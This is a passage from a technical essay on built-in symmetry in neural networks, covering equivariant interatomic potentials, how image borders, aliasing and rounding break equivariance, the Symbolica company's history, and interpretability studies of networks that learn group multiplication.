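A large dataset contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so a network can learn rotational symmetry from it, but no dataset could cover every ordering of the atoms. Developers therefore almost always build in permutation symmetry, while many leave rotation to training. The "unconstrained" networks in these comparisons are unconstrained only with respect to rotation and sometimes energy conservation. Even the standard transformer of Brehmer and colleagues treats its triangles as an unordered set. Both of their networks also move each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved predictions in preliminary tests.

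### AlphaFold 3 and interatomic potentials

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, is the best-known system to drop built-in rotation equivariance. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers, like those of a system for predicting the shapes of small molecules, found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead. Proteína, a protein generator that *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) describes as similar to AlphaFold 3, also learns rotation from augmented data.

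AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can work without guaranteed equivariance. It is weaker evidence of how much equivariance helps, because it differs from its predecessor in many other ways. Potentials for materials allow a closer comparison, since developers submit models with and without built-in equivariance to the same public tests.

The most widely used benchmark is Matbench Discovery, which covers inorganic crystals. In its main task, the model adjusts a crystal's geometry and then predicts whether the crystal is stable (*EquiformerV3*, 2026). The combined score gives 50 per cent of its weight to this classification, 40 per cent to thermal conductivity and 10 per cent to the accuracy of the adjusted geometry (*DPA4*, 2026).

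Bigi and colleagues tested PET, a potential with 730 million weights and no built-in rotation symmetry. It scored 0.924 at classifying stable crystals, against 0.925 for the equivariant eSEN, and had the lowest thermal-conductivity error of the five leading open models in their comparison. On a separate set of molecular tests, a smaller PET predicted energies better than eSEN in all seven categories and forces better in five. The smaller PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was similar. For the crystal results, they averaged PET's predictions over many rotations, which restores much of the symmetry after training. The averaging significantly affected only the geometry score.

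Equivariant designs have since become much faster. *FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) presents a family of equivariant potentials from ByteDance. Most of the computation in such networks goes into combining directional features separately for every pair of neighbouring atoms. FACTO does the heavy calculations once per atom and leaves only simple multiplications and sums for the pairs. The table gives some of the paper's reported scores and speeds, with speed in predictions per second for 1,000 silicon atoms.

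| Model | Rotation symmetry | Combined score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | built in | 0.902 | 1.8 |
| FACTO, largest | built in | 0.890 | 29.8 |
| eSEN | built in | 0.888 | 1.8 |
| ORB v3 | learned | 0.860 | 14.3 |
| FACTO, smallest | built in | 0.855 | 149.6 |

The smallest FACTO model comes within 0.005 of ORB v3 and runs about ten times as fast. When Liu and colleagues added ranks for molecular dynamics and for pairs of atoms, the four FACTO models took the top four places among 46, and ORB v3 came sixth. FACTO's developers ran this comparison themselves, and they don't list a speed for PET. Even so, the results undermine the common argument that equivariance is inherently slow, because FACTO guarantees it for rotations and is still fast and accurate.

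### When small violations matter

An approximate symmetry is often good enough, but it can change a result qualitatively, as Bigi and colleagues show with titanium. In the body-centred cubic arrangement, symmetry makes the force on every atom exactly zero, although the arrangement is unstable without heat. A simulation that starts there with an equivariant model therefore stays there. With PET, small errors break the symmetry, and the simulated crystal moves to a more stable arrangement.

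The error helps users who want a stable crystal but causes trouble for those who want to study the cubic one. Bigi and colleagues relaxed nearly 257,000 crystals with PET. At the default tolerance of 0.01 ångströms, their software recognised the original symmetry in only 70 per cent of them. A tolerance of 0.1 ångströms raised the figure to 88 per cent. Users can also remove the parts of the forces that break a known symmetry.

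Energy conservation is a separate guarantee. If a network predicts a single energy and obtains the forces from that energy's derivatives, a particle that returns to its starting point has gained no energy from those forces. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster, but they may not correspond to any energy. For example, a force of (−y, x) at the point (x, y) pushes a particle anticlockwise around the origin and adds energy on every lap.

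Models that predict forces directly often do worse in simulations than models that derive them from energy, even when their test errors are as low. Bigi and colleagues therefore recommend direct forces mainly for the first stage of training, or combined with conservative forces during a simulation. They trained PET for crystals on direct forces and then fine-tuned it to derive forces from energy. The final architecture guarantees energy conservation but not rotation symmetry, whose absence did less harm in practice.

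### Recursion and algorithms

Proponents of categorical deep learning expect built-in structure to help most where symmetry groups do not apply. In April 2024, Gavranović commented on a blog post by the mathematician John Baez, *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), that transformers learn group symmetries but fail at structured recursion, citing papers on recursion from 2023 and early 2024. Andrew Dudzik and other co-authors of the position paper made a similar case in December 2025 in *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Dudzik argued that language models recognise patterns in sums but lack an internal mechanism for carrying a digit.

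Carrying is difficult for a system that relies on surface patterns, because one digit can change the whole answer: 998 + 1 is 999, but 999 + 1 is 1000. It is easy for a fold. The list contains pairs of digits, and the state holds the carry and the digits already written. To add 457 and 268, the fold starts at the right:

- 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1
- 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1
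- 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so write 7, which gives 725

The rule for one step has only 200 cases, because each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry has two. A network that gets all 200 right and copies the written digits correctly can add numbers of any length, including lengths it wasn't trained on.

The layout alone does not ensure this. The network might store the carry as a decimal number and pass on only 0.9 of it at each step. In a sum such as 9,999,999 + 1, the carry would then shrink to 0.53 after six steps and 0.48 after seven. If the network treats anything below 0.5 as no carry, it fails on long numbers even though it works on short ones. Rounding the carry to 0 or 1 after every step prevents this, since 0.9 becomes 1 again.

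Forcing a network into discrete states also makes it easier to check, because a person can test all 200 cases and then reason step by step that every longer sum will be right. Testing every case becomes impractical if the state is large, since 100 binary values have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Training is also harder. A small change in a weight usually leaves a rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the weight. Designers can instead use a smooth function and sharpen it gradually, as with β in Nye's logical networks, but the guarantee then depends on how sharp the function finally becomes.

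Graph algorithms suggest another kind of structure. Suppose each node stores the length of the shortest route found so far and receives new lengths from its neighbours. If a node holds 9 and receives 7 and 5, taking the minimum gives 5 in either order, and receiving the 5 again changes nothing. A standard graph network makes all its nodes exchange messages at the same time, even though most may have nothing new to send. Dudzik and colleagues use an algebraic rule called a cocycle condition to design graph networks whose results do not depend on when each node handles its messages. This guarantee would hold even if the network had learned to compute the wrong lengths.

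Gavranović's claim about recursion no longer describes what language-model systems can do. Systems in 2026 write and run recursive programs, and Symbolica built its own puzzle-solving agent on a general language model. The claim still holds in a narrower sense for the architecture, because a standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a longer calculation has to continue in the text the model writes or in an outside program. Building recursion into the network might be more efficient, but a program written by a language model has a safety advantage, since people can read and test it even if they do not understand the network that wrote it.

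### The general-methods objection

The main argument against built-in structure comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform systems with human knowledge built in. On this view, time spent deriving an architecture from algebra is probably wasted, because a larger ordinary network will learn whatever was useful in the algebra.

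*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute for interatomic potentials. Creed and colleagues report that the efficiency gained from equivariance often disappears in comparisons that account for the extra weights it brings. Defenders of built-in structure reply that symmetries and conservation laws are facts about the physical world, unlike the rules of thumb that earlier AI researchers programmed into their systems. The review leaves open whether such structure still helps at extreme scale.

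People raised the same objection to Symbolica in the 2024 forum thread *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*. One participant bet against commercial success because of Sutton's argument. Another replied that because Symbolica's networks still learn, the argument does not strictly apply as long as they can use more compute. Convolutional networks and FACTO support this reply, since both learn their weights within a fixed structure. The condition about compute is harder to meet, because a structure that computers handle slowly can lose to a simpler network even if it needs fewer operations. FACTO met this condition through careful engineering of the calculations, not through symmetry alone.

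Another objection in the thread was that structured methods have done poorly on tasks with irregular boundaries. This matters more for categorical deep learning than the evidence from molecules does. Rotation symmetry is exact, physicists know it in advance, and it applies to every molecule. Nobody has an equally complete description of how to argue about medicine or law, so a designer would have to build in a partial or mistaken one. Addition and formal proof are better candidates because they have exact rules. Success with molecules supports building in structure where people already know it precisely, but it is little evidence that doing so would help with general reasoning.

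### The case of Symbolica

Symbolica tried to turn the programme into a business. George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded it around 2022 and raised $2 million to work on symbolic reasoning. Gavranović and Lessard, then its research leads, wrote in another comment on Baez's post that the company originally planned to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs (graphs whose links can join more than two nodes). They say this approach proved unviable. In late 2023, after Gavranović had finished his doctoral thesis, the company moved much of its effort to categorical deep learning.

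A $31 million funding round followed. According to Gavranović and Lessard, investors responded both to the progress on category theory and to a text model from a separate engineering team, so the funding cannot be taken as their judgement of the mathematics alone.

At the launch, Morgan promised much more than the position paper had. He expected much smaller models that need less data. He also told VentureBeat that describing an architecture describes what it is learning, and called this "a one-way ticket to interpretability". That claim does not follow, because the same architecture can compute either AND or OR, depending on its weights.

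Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, reported that Morgan had never been fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists, one of whom had to leave the office at once, and another resigned. Nondisclosure agreements prevent them from discussing the events in public. Baez did not work at the company, counts many people in the field as friends, and does not give Morgan's side, so his account warrants some caution. By then Neil Ghani, one of the category theorists Symbolica had hired, was working with Glaive, a non-profit that applies category theory to AI verification with funding from the British research agency ARIA.

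Symbolica still presents its categorical research on its website, but states there that it has "not yet solved" general-purpose program synthesis and that success is not guaranteed. It offers a product called Agentica as a first step.

Symbolica raised money on this idea and lost the people who developed it before outsiders learned whether it works. The departures are poor evidence that the idea fails, since Baez attributes them to a disagreement over direction and not to a failed experiment. A fair test would train the categorical architecture and an ordinary network on the same data with the same amount of compute, as Brehmer and colleagues did for equivariance, but Symbolica has apparently not published one.

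## Checking the guarantee and finding what it leaves open

Image borders, pooling layers and rounding can all break a symmetry that holds in theory, so developers have to test the running program before relying on an equivariance theorem. A program that passes may still have learned almost any function that satisfies the constraint, and developers need a separate argument to show how much the constraint rules out.

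### Testing the running network

The test follows the commuting square from the two-pixel example.

1. Take a sample of inputs x and transformations g.
2. Transform each input and run the network, which gives f(g·x).
3. Run the network on the original input and transform the output, which gives g·f(x).
4. Report the size of the difference, next to the network's ordinary prediction error.

The last comparison indicates whether a violation matters. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) made it in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* for PET, the interatomic potential without built-in rotation symmetry. They rotated and reflected each structure, turned the predictions back to the original orientation, and measured their spread around the mean. The median ratio of this spread to the total error was 10 per cent for energies, 31 per cent for directly predicted forces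 and 26 per cent for directly predicted stresses, so most of the error had other causes.

A network can have a low equivariance error and still predict badly, since one that always gives the same answer is perfectly invariant. Domina and colleagues saw a mild case of this when the equivariance error for one part of the stress rose during training. The error started low because the untrained network's predictions were close to zero and so hardly changed under rotation.

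The test also covers only the transformations that someone tries. Many atomic models have symmetry under rotations built in, but not under reflections, and they pass any test that uses only rotations. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) checks reflections with a crystal whose mirror symmetry forces one component of the stress to be zero. If a model predicts any other value, it treats the crystal and its mirror image differently. In a simulation where the crystal's cell can change shape, that error slowly distorts the cell's angles.

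*E2Former-V3* (2026) tested its potential under rotations before training, using random weights, and found a relative force deviation of 0.002 per cent. It did not repeat the test on the final trained models. Random weights are a fair test of the code, because the guarantee should hold for all weights. But the test was run with a faster, less precise number format switched off, so the result does not carry over to a program that uses that format.

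### How image borders reveal position

Suppose a convolution on a row of four pixels replaces each pixel with its left neighbour. The first pixel has no left neighbour, so the program supplies a zero, as image networks commonly do. The network then outputs the largest value in the row.

- A bright pixel on the left, (5, 0, 0, 0), becomes (0, 5, 0, 0), and the network reports 5.
- A bright pixel on the right, (0, 0, 0, 5), becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), because its copy falls outside the row, and the network reports 0.

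This network's output can depend on whether a pattern is on the left or the right, although in theory a convolution followed by a maximum ignores position. If the row wraps round, the second case gives (5, 0, 0, 0) and the network outputs 5 again, but joining opposite edges of a photograph can create false patterns. The designer can also make the convolution's output longer than its input, so that no copy falls off the end.

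Training produces filters like this one. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same patch at the top left or bottom right of an image. A network with a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and a final maximum learned to tell the two positions apart perfectly. Deeper networks can do this even when the patch is far from the border. ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, still succeeded with a black border of 128 pixels on every side, which is more than the 112 pixels between the center of a standard 224 by 224 image and its edges.

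*Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that zero padding gives a network more information about position than the other common ways to fill an image's border. This information can improve accuracy, because the sky tends to be at the top of a photograph. But it also means that using convolutional layers is not enough to guarantee shift invariance.

### Downsampling and aliasing

Most image networks shrink the image between layers. If a layer does this by keeping the larger of each pair of pixels, starting from the left, a row of five loses its last pixel because it has no partner. The row (9, 0, 0, 0, 0) then gives (9, 0), but its mirror image gives (0, 0). In a row of six, every pixel has a partner, so reversing the input just reverses the output.

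*Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) gives the general rule. If a layer looks at windows k pixels wide and moves s pixels at a time, it preserves symmetry under quarter turns only if the image width minus k is a multiple of s. Here 5 − 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2, but 6 − 2 = 4 is. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert trained a supposedly rotation-invariant network to tell an image from its own quarter turn, which should be impossible. With k = 3 and s = 2, the network told the two apart perfectly when the image was 32 pixels wide and failed when it was 33 pixels wide.

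They also trained image classifiers on standard photographs and tested them on the usual images and on images rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly on two standard collections.

| Network | CIFAR-10, usual | CIFAR-10, rotated | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.20 | 52.68 | 70.00 | 48.10 |
| equivariant layers, unsuitable image size | 94.80 | 79.19 | 72.48 | 60.01 |
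| equivariant layers, suitable image size | 93.41 | 93.41 | 72.55 | 72.55 |

The last network scores the same on both kinds of image, as exact symmetry requires. The faulty network is slightly more accurate on the usual CIFAR-10 images, so someone who looked only at the standard score would prefer it. Training can also make the fault worse. On ImageNet, the equivariance error in the last stage of the faulty network was higher after training than with random weights.

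Shifts have a similar problem. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) notes that when a layer moves two pixels at a time, only shifts of the input by an even number of pixels correspond to a shift of the output. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021) offers ways to shrink an image while preserving exact equivariance. Edixhoven and colleagues say these methods require extra computation.

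Real scenes also move by fractions of a pixel. If a pattern has three full waves across a row of four pixels, the pixels record (1, 0, −1, 0), just as they would for a single wave. If the pattern then moves right by a third of a pixel, they record (0, −1, 0, 1), which is the first recording shifted one whole pixel to the left. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

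Networks create such fine patterns themselves. ReLU puts sharp corners in a smooth wave, which adds finer waves that the pixels may be too coarse to represent. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, argue that aliasing is the main way image networks lose equivariance to continuous movements. The theorem about convolution still holds, since it covers only shifts by whole pixels. A test that uses only whole-pixel shifts will miss the aliasing that ReLU causes.

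### Rounding

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of the terms can slightly change a sum even when it shouldn't. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 when added from left to right, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1.

Faster number formats keep fewer digits. *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models through Low-Precision Emulation* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) tested two rotation-equivariant models against a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The 32-bit format passed. TF32, which graphics cards can run about seven times as fast, narrowly failed, and BF16's error was roughly 100 times larger than TF32's. Lu and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by splitting each number into two 8-bit integers. This version passed the test and made simulations with one of the models 3.3 times as fast.

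Users may not know which precision they are getting. According to *E3J* (2026), the equivariance library e3nn has a numerical error of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ unless the user changes a default setting, while the other libraries tested stay at or below about 10⁻⁷. Compressing a network so that it needs less computation can harm equivariance more. In *Preserving Continuous Symmetry in Discrete Spaces* (2026), plain 8-bit rounding gave a rotation error of 5.23 meV/Å (a unit of force), compared with an ordinary prediction error of about 22. A compression method designed around the symmetry reduced the rotation error to 0.15. Even small errors of this kind can add up over a long simulation and heat the simulated material.

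Repeating the test at higher precision helps find the cause. *How simple can you go?* (2025) did this for a transformer without built-in rotation symmetry. The random differences between orientations disappeared, so rounding had caused them. The network still predicted slightly larger forces for one half of all directions, and this bias comes from what it learned.

### Symmetry in networks that were not built for it

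Gruver and colleagues measured how much symmetry ordinary image networks acquire in training. To compute their measure, the Lie derivative, for rotations, they rotate the input by an angle t, run the network, rotate the output back if it is an image, and calculate how fast the result changes with t at t = 0. This rate is zero for an equivariant network. They then use the chain rule to divide the total equivariance error among the layers.

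Across 410 trained classifiers, more accurate networks were generally more equivariant. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers, which have no such symmetry built in. Aliasing reduces symmetry in both kinds of network, in their nonlinear functions and where they reduce the image's resolution. Blurring the image before shrinking it removes the finest patterns, and this improved one convolutional network, but larger models, more data and better training methods had a greater effect.

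This study, which is behind Gavranović's comment to Baez about transformers and group symmetries, supports the comment for small movements of images similar to the training data. On images unlike the training data, such as medical scans, the equivariance error was larger for both convolutional networks and transformers. For molecules, *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* found that networks without built-in rotation symmetry learn it early. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for 2 per cent or less of their loss on held-out data.

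Hidden layers are harder to test because we may not know how their contents should transform. For example, suppose a filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. Rotating the image by 180 degrees moves the filter's outputs to new positions and reverses their signs. This change is regular, but a test that accounts only for the change in position will report a large error.

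*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that the Lie-derivative test of equivariance can be misleading. The best possible score is zero, but when four networks were compared on sets of points in the plane, the test ranked the exactly equivariant one last.

| Network | Lie-derivative error | Error on their own measure |
|---|---|---|
| exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.000 |
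| ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.3702 | 0.009 |
| ordinary, trained without them | 0.6413 | 0.042 |
| ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.460 |

The untrained network did well on the first test because its output hardly changed whatever the input. The paper's own measure tests whether pairs of inputs that the network represents similarly before a rotation are still represented similarly after it, so it needs fewer assumptions about how features transform. It can rule out exact equivariance but cannot prove it, and it largely misses damage from careless downsampling, which in one experiment raised the direct equivariance error by 62 per cent. The criticism applies mainly to hidden layers, whereas the comparison of 410 classifiers by Gruver and colleagues used final class scores, which should not change under a small shift.

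### Universal approximation

Networks that pass the test equally well can still compute different functions. *Tensor Channel Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Polarizability Prediction* (2026) compared models that predict how an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. Under 64 rotations of each molecule, every model was equivariant to within about 10⁻⁵. In the same units, the average prediction error on those rotated molecules was 0.191 for the established model MACE and 0.151 for the new model.

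Universal approximation theorems show how far such differences can go. They extend the classical approximation result for ordinary networks to networks with a built-in symmetry. For a finite group, the argument is short. Let f be any continuous function with the required symmetry, and choose a bounded, closed region of inputs that the group maps to itself. By the classical result, some ordinary network N stays within ε of f throughout that region. Now define a new network that averages N over the group:

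N̄(x) = average over all g of g⁻¹·N(g·x)

This network is exactly equivariant, because transforming x only changes the order of the terms. Each term is within ε of f(x), since f(x) = g⁻¹·f(g·x) and these transformations do not lengthen outputs. The average is therefore within ε of f(x) too. For a compact group such as the rotations, an integral replaces the average. Shifts over unlimited distances do not form a compact group, so they need a different argument.

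Maruyama proves a version for categories whose arrows need not have inverses. Networks of finite depth can come as close as one likes to any continuous map that satisfies the naturality condition, for finitely many objects and a compact set of inputs at each. The main conditions are:

- The activation function is continuous, is not a polynomial, and has a bounded slope.
- The arrows carry enough information to tell different inputs apart.
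- There is an equivariant way to merge the results carried along different arrows. For compact groups, averaging does this.

A symmetry constraint does not guarantee safety, because a harmful function can satisfy it. Suppose a hospital uses a rotation-invariant network to look for tumours. One rotation-invariant function returns "healthy" whenever a certain mark appears on the scan, in any orientation. A large enough network can approximate this function, provided the output changes gradually between marked and unmarked scans so that the function is continuous. A simpler example is a network that labels every scan healthy, which is invariant under every group.

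These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist in a large enough network, but not that training will find them. A particular architecture may also be too small or otherwise too restricted to meet their conditions. For example, a graph network may have too few layers to carry a value across a ring. So universal approximation shows that an equivariant network isn't necessarily safe, but it isn't evidence that a given trained network is harmful.

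### Wrapping an opaque network

The average in that proof can also be used in practice. Let N(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂, which gives 11 for (2, 5) and 17 for (5, 2). Averaging over both orders gives 14 for either input, so the averaged network is exactly invariant to swapping. This would also hold if N had a trillion weights that nobody understood. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) notes, for models of atomic forces, that each prediction requires one run per member of the group, which means 24 runs for the rotations of a cube. Hänseroth and Dreßler give the case that needs the least extra computation, in which averaging over a structure and its mirror image doubles the computation and removes the forbidden stress to within rounding.

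Averaging over all orders of ten items would take 3,628,800 runs. Canonicalisation needs only one, because it first puts every input in a standard form. Sorting the two pixels from small to large turns both (2, 5) and (5, 2) into (2, 5), so N gives 11 for both. However, a tiny change in the input can greatly change the standard form. Suppose the standard form of a ring of three pixels starts from the brightest pixel. The ring (5, 4.9, 0) is already in standard form, but brightening the second pixel to 5.1 changes the standard form to (5.1, 0, 5). The network may then give a very different answer, although it is still exactly invariant to shifts.

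Neither method changes the inside of N. People can add an exact guarantee to any network from outside, so the guarantee alone is not evidence that anyone understands the network.

In a network that is equivariant layer by layer, every intermediate result transforms in a known way, and in the graph layer with seven weights, each weight even had a meaning. A wrapped network may lack any such internal structure, so a defender of built-in structure can correctly object that wrapping shows too little. But this objection bases the case for transparency on the layers rather than on the guarantee, which both networks share. Whether the layers are understandable then depends on the trained network.

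### When the fold equations exclude nothing

For lists, the guarantee consists of the two fold equations, which every recurrent network satisfies, whatever its cell computes. Suppose one cell keeps a running total of payments, and another does the same but resets the total to zero after any payment of exactly 7,777. Both satisfy the equations on every list. Testing the equations can reveal a programming error, such as a cell that uses different weights at different steps, but it cannot distinguish the correct cell from the one that resets.

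The same equations specify what the network must compute if a designer writes the starting value and the rule by hand, but if training is free to choose both, they guarantee only that the network applies one rule repeatedly. What it means for a network to "satisfy an algebraic law" therefore depends on whether a person or the training process set the operations in that law.

### Counting what a structure leaves open

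The arguments so far favour the sceptic, but a small count shows that structure can also exclude almost all functions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that map each input to yes or no. An invariant function must have the same output for all inputs that the symmetry connects, so if the symmetry sorts the inputs into m classes, 2ᵐ functions remain.

- **Reversal.** There are 32 inputs that read the same in both directions, and the other 992 form 496 pairs, which makes 528 classes.
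- **Cyclic shifts.** Of the inputs, 990 form 99 classes of ten. The other 34 repeat themselves, like 0101010101, and form nine smaller classes, which makes 108.
- **All permutations.** Only the number of ones matters, and it can be anything from 0 to 10, which makes 11 classes.

| Required invariance | Classes of inputs | Functions left |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴, about 10³⁰⁸ |
| reversal | 528 | 2⁵²⁸, about 10¹⁵⁹ |
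| cyclic shifts | 108 | 2¹⁰⁸, about 10³² |
| all permutations | 11 | 2¹¹ = 2,048 |

In the last case, a person can learn everything about the network's behaviour by testing 11 inputs, one for each possible number of ones, without looking at the weights. This works only if the guarantee holds exactly in the running program, which is a good reason to do the tests above first. The 2,048 functions still include "always yes" and "always no", but the 11 tests would detect either one.

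Symmetries of images are far too small to make checking one input per class practical. A class contains at most as many inputs as the symmetry group has members. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels and only 784 shifts, so at least 2⁷⁷⁴ classes remain. The same shifts cut the number of weights in a linear layer by a factor of 784, so a large saving in weights can still leave far too many inputs to check.

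For folds, the size of the state determines how much is left open. A machine that reads bits and has four states can start in any of the four. Its rule picks one of four next states for each of the eight combinations of state and bit, so there are 4⁸ possible rules, and there are 2⁴ ways to label the states yes or no. Such machines can therefore compute at most 2²² functions, about four million, on lists of every length, and a person can check a machine's rule by trying all eight combinations. A recurrent network whose state holds 1,000 numbers of 32 bits has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ states. Its state can store any list of up to 30,000 bits, so if the cell is flexible enough, the fold equations exclude no function on lists up to that length.

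## Reading what the trained network has learned

When a structure allows too many functions for researchers to identify the learned one by testing one input per class, they have to look inside the trained network. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this, tries to recover the algorithm that the weights carry out. Known algebra might shorten the work, either because there are fewer separate parts to explain or because researchers know in advance what to look for.

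### When labels and behaviour have to agree

An explanation can sound right and still not fit the network, which is why Gauderis and colleagues require the labels on a model's parts to agree with the labels on their behaviour. Let F be the functor that fills each box of the wiring diagram with a concrete function, I_S the map that labels each box, and I_C the map that labels each function according to its behaviour. Every box must then satisfy

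I_S(box) = I_C(F(box))

The unit computes AND when its constant is −15 and OR when it is −5. If someone labels its box "AND" and further training moves the constant from −15 to −5, the equation fails. A rule that assigns labels from the architecture alone therefore cannot satisfy the equation for both constants.

Gauderis and colleagues measure faithfulness, their other requirement, as the distance between each part's function and the function someone could rebuild from its label, over a chosen set of inputs. On inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the AND unit differs from true AND by at most 0.007, so the label is faithful at a tolerance of 0.01 but not at 0.001. Faithfulness always depends on which inputs are checked, since the label "AND" doesn't specify an output for an input like (0.8, 0.8), where the unit outputs 0.73.

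They measure complexity as the number of bits needed to describe the wiring, the function in each distinct box, and the link between those functions and human concepts. They prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the explanation, and look for the shortest explanation that stays within the tolerance.

Algebraic structure reduces some of the work of describing a trained network. A recurrent network that applies one cell fifty times needs only that cell described, while a network of fifty layers with separate weights needs fifty descriptions. Algebra can also suggest a better diagram. The two-pixel layer with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is a single box with four numbers to explain, but redrawing it in terms of the sum and difference of the pixels leaves only two.

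Redrawing a network may not shorten the description that links its parts to human concepts. If a redrawing saves 1,000 bits on wiring and functions but makes the parts so strange that explaining them takes 1,500 more, the explanation has become worse. Gauderis and colleagues expect compression to help in most cases, because they conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model. Much of the method's practical appeal depends on this conjecture, though their theorems do not. The number of bits needed to link a function to human concepts varies from one interpreter to another, and Gauderis and colleagues offer no direct way to measure it.

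An engineer can often flatten several layers into one, or spread one computation over several, so the number of layers is an implementation choice. A symmetry of the whole network also does not determine where the meaningful boundaries within it lie. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) found cases in which a network is equivariant but its individual layers are not, though they conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant will have equivariant layers.

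### Group multiplication: the representation account

The clearest test of whether known algebra helps in reading a trained network comes from small networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group. The main example is S₅, the group of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120² = 14,400 possible questions. The network has one hidden layer and no built-in knowledge of groups, so it receives each shuffle as an arbitrary symbol. The researchers, however, already know the structure of S₅ in detail.

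Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour can be a rotation by 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the algorithm would

1. turn the inputs into rotations by 270 and 150 degrees
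2. combine them into a rotation by 420 degrees, which is the same as 60
3. give each candidate answer c the score 2cos(60° − 30°c)

The correct answer, c = 2, has a score of 2, while c = 3 has a score of 1.73 and c = 8 has a score of −2. For other groups, the score is the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and it is also highest for the correct answer.

Every representation breaks down into irreducible ones, which do not break down any further. S₅ has six of these besides the trivial one. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, only two mattered, a one-dimensional representation that records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps and a four-dimensional one. These two explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's 120 output scores, and deleting the rest did not harm performance. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 belonged to the four-dimensional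 representation, seven belonged to the one-dimensional one, and two never fired. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to the product in the four-dimensional representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing.

The researchers found the same family of algorithms across seven groups and two kinds of network. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations, and different numbers of them. The researchers could therefore use the algebra to list the candidate representations, but they still had to examine each network to see which ones it used.

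### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct input values, and that each value corresponded to a coset, a set of shuffles such as "all those that move the card in place 1 to place 3".

Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 1 to place 5. If the first shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to place 5, then the combined shuffle passes the test exactly when k = m. In one example, one shuffle's contributions for the five places are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the other's are the same with the signs reversed.

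- If k = 2 and m = 2, the contributions are 2 and −2. They cancel, so the neuron stays silent.
- If k = 2 and m = 4, they are 2 and 2. The neuron fires, which rules out a move from place 1 to place 5.
- If k = 4 and m = 2, they are −2 and −2. The sum is negative, and ReLU turns it into zero.

In the last case, the neuron fails to activate even though the card does not end up in place 5. A second neuron with all the signs reversed detects this case. Together, the tests for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places identify any shuffle of five cards by elimination.

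Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. Reversing the signs of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing them for both inputs left it at 100 per cent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which would let one neuron replace two, cut the loss by a factor of about five million. They argued that the representation account does not predict this improvement. They also said that most of the earlier evidence fitted the coset account equally well, and that they found no sign of the network multiplying matrices except in the one-dimensional case.

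Two careful teams studied the same small architecture on the same task, whose mathematics was fully worked out in advance, and disagreed about the algorithm the network had learned. This suggests that interpreting a network will be even harder when its task has no such theory.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

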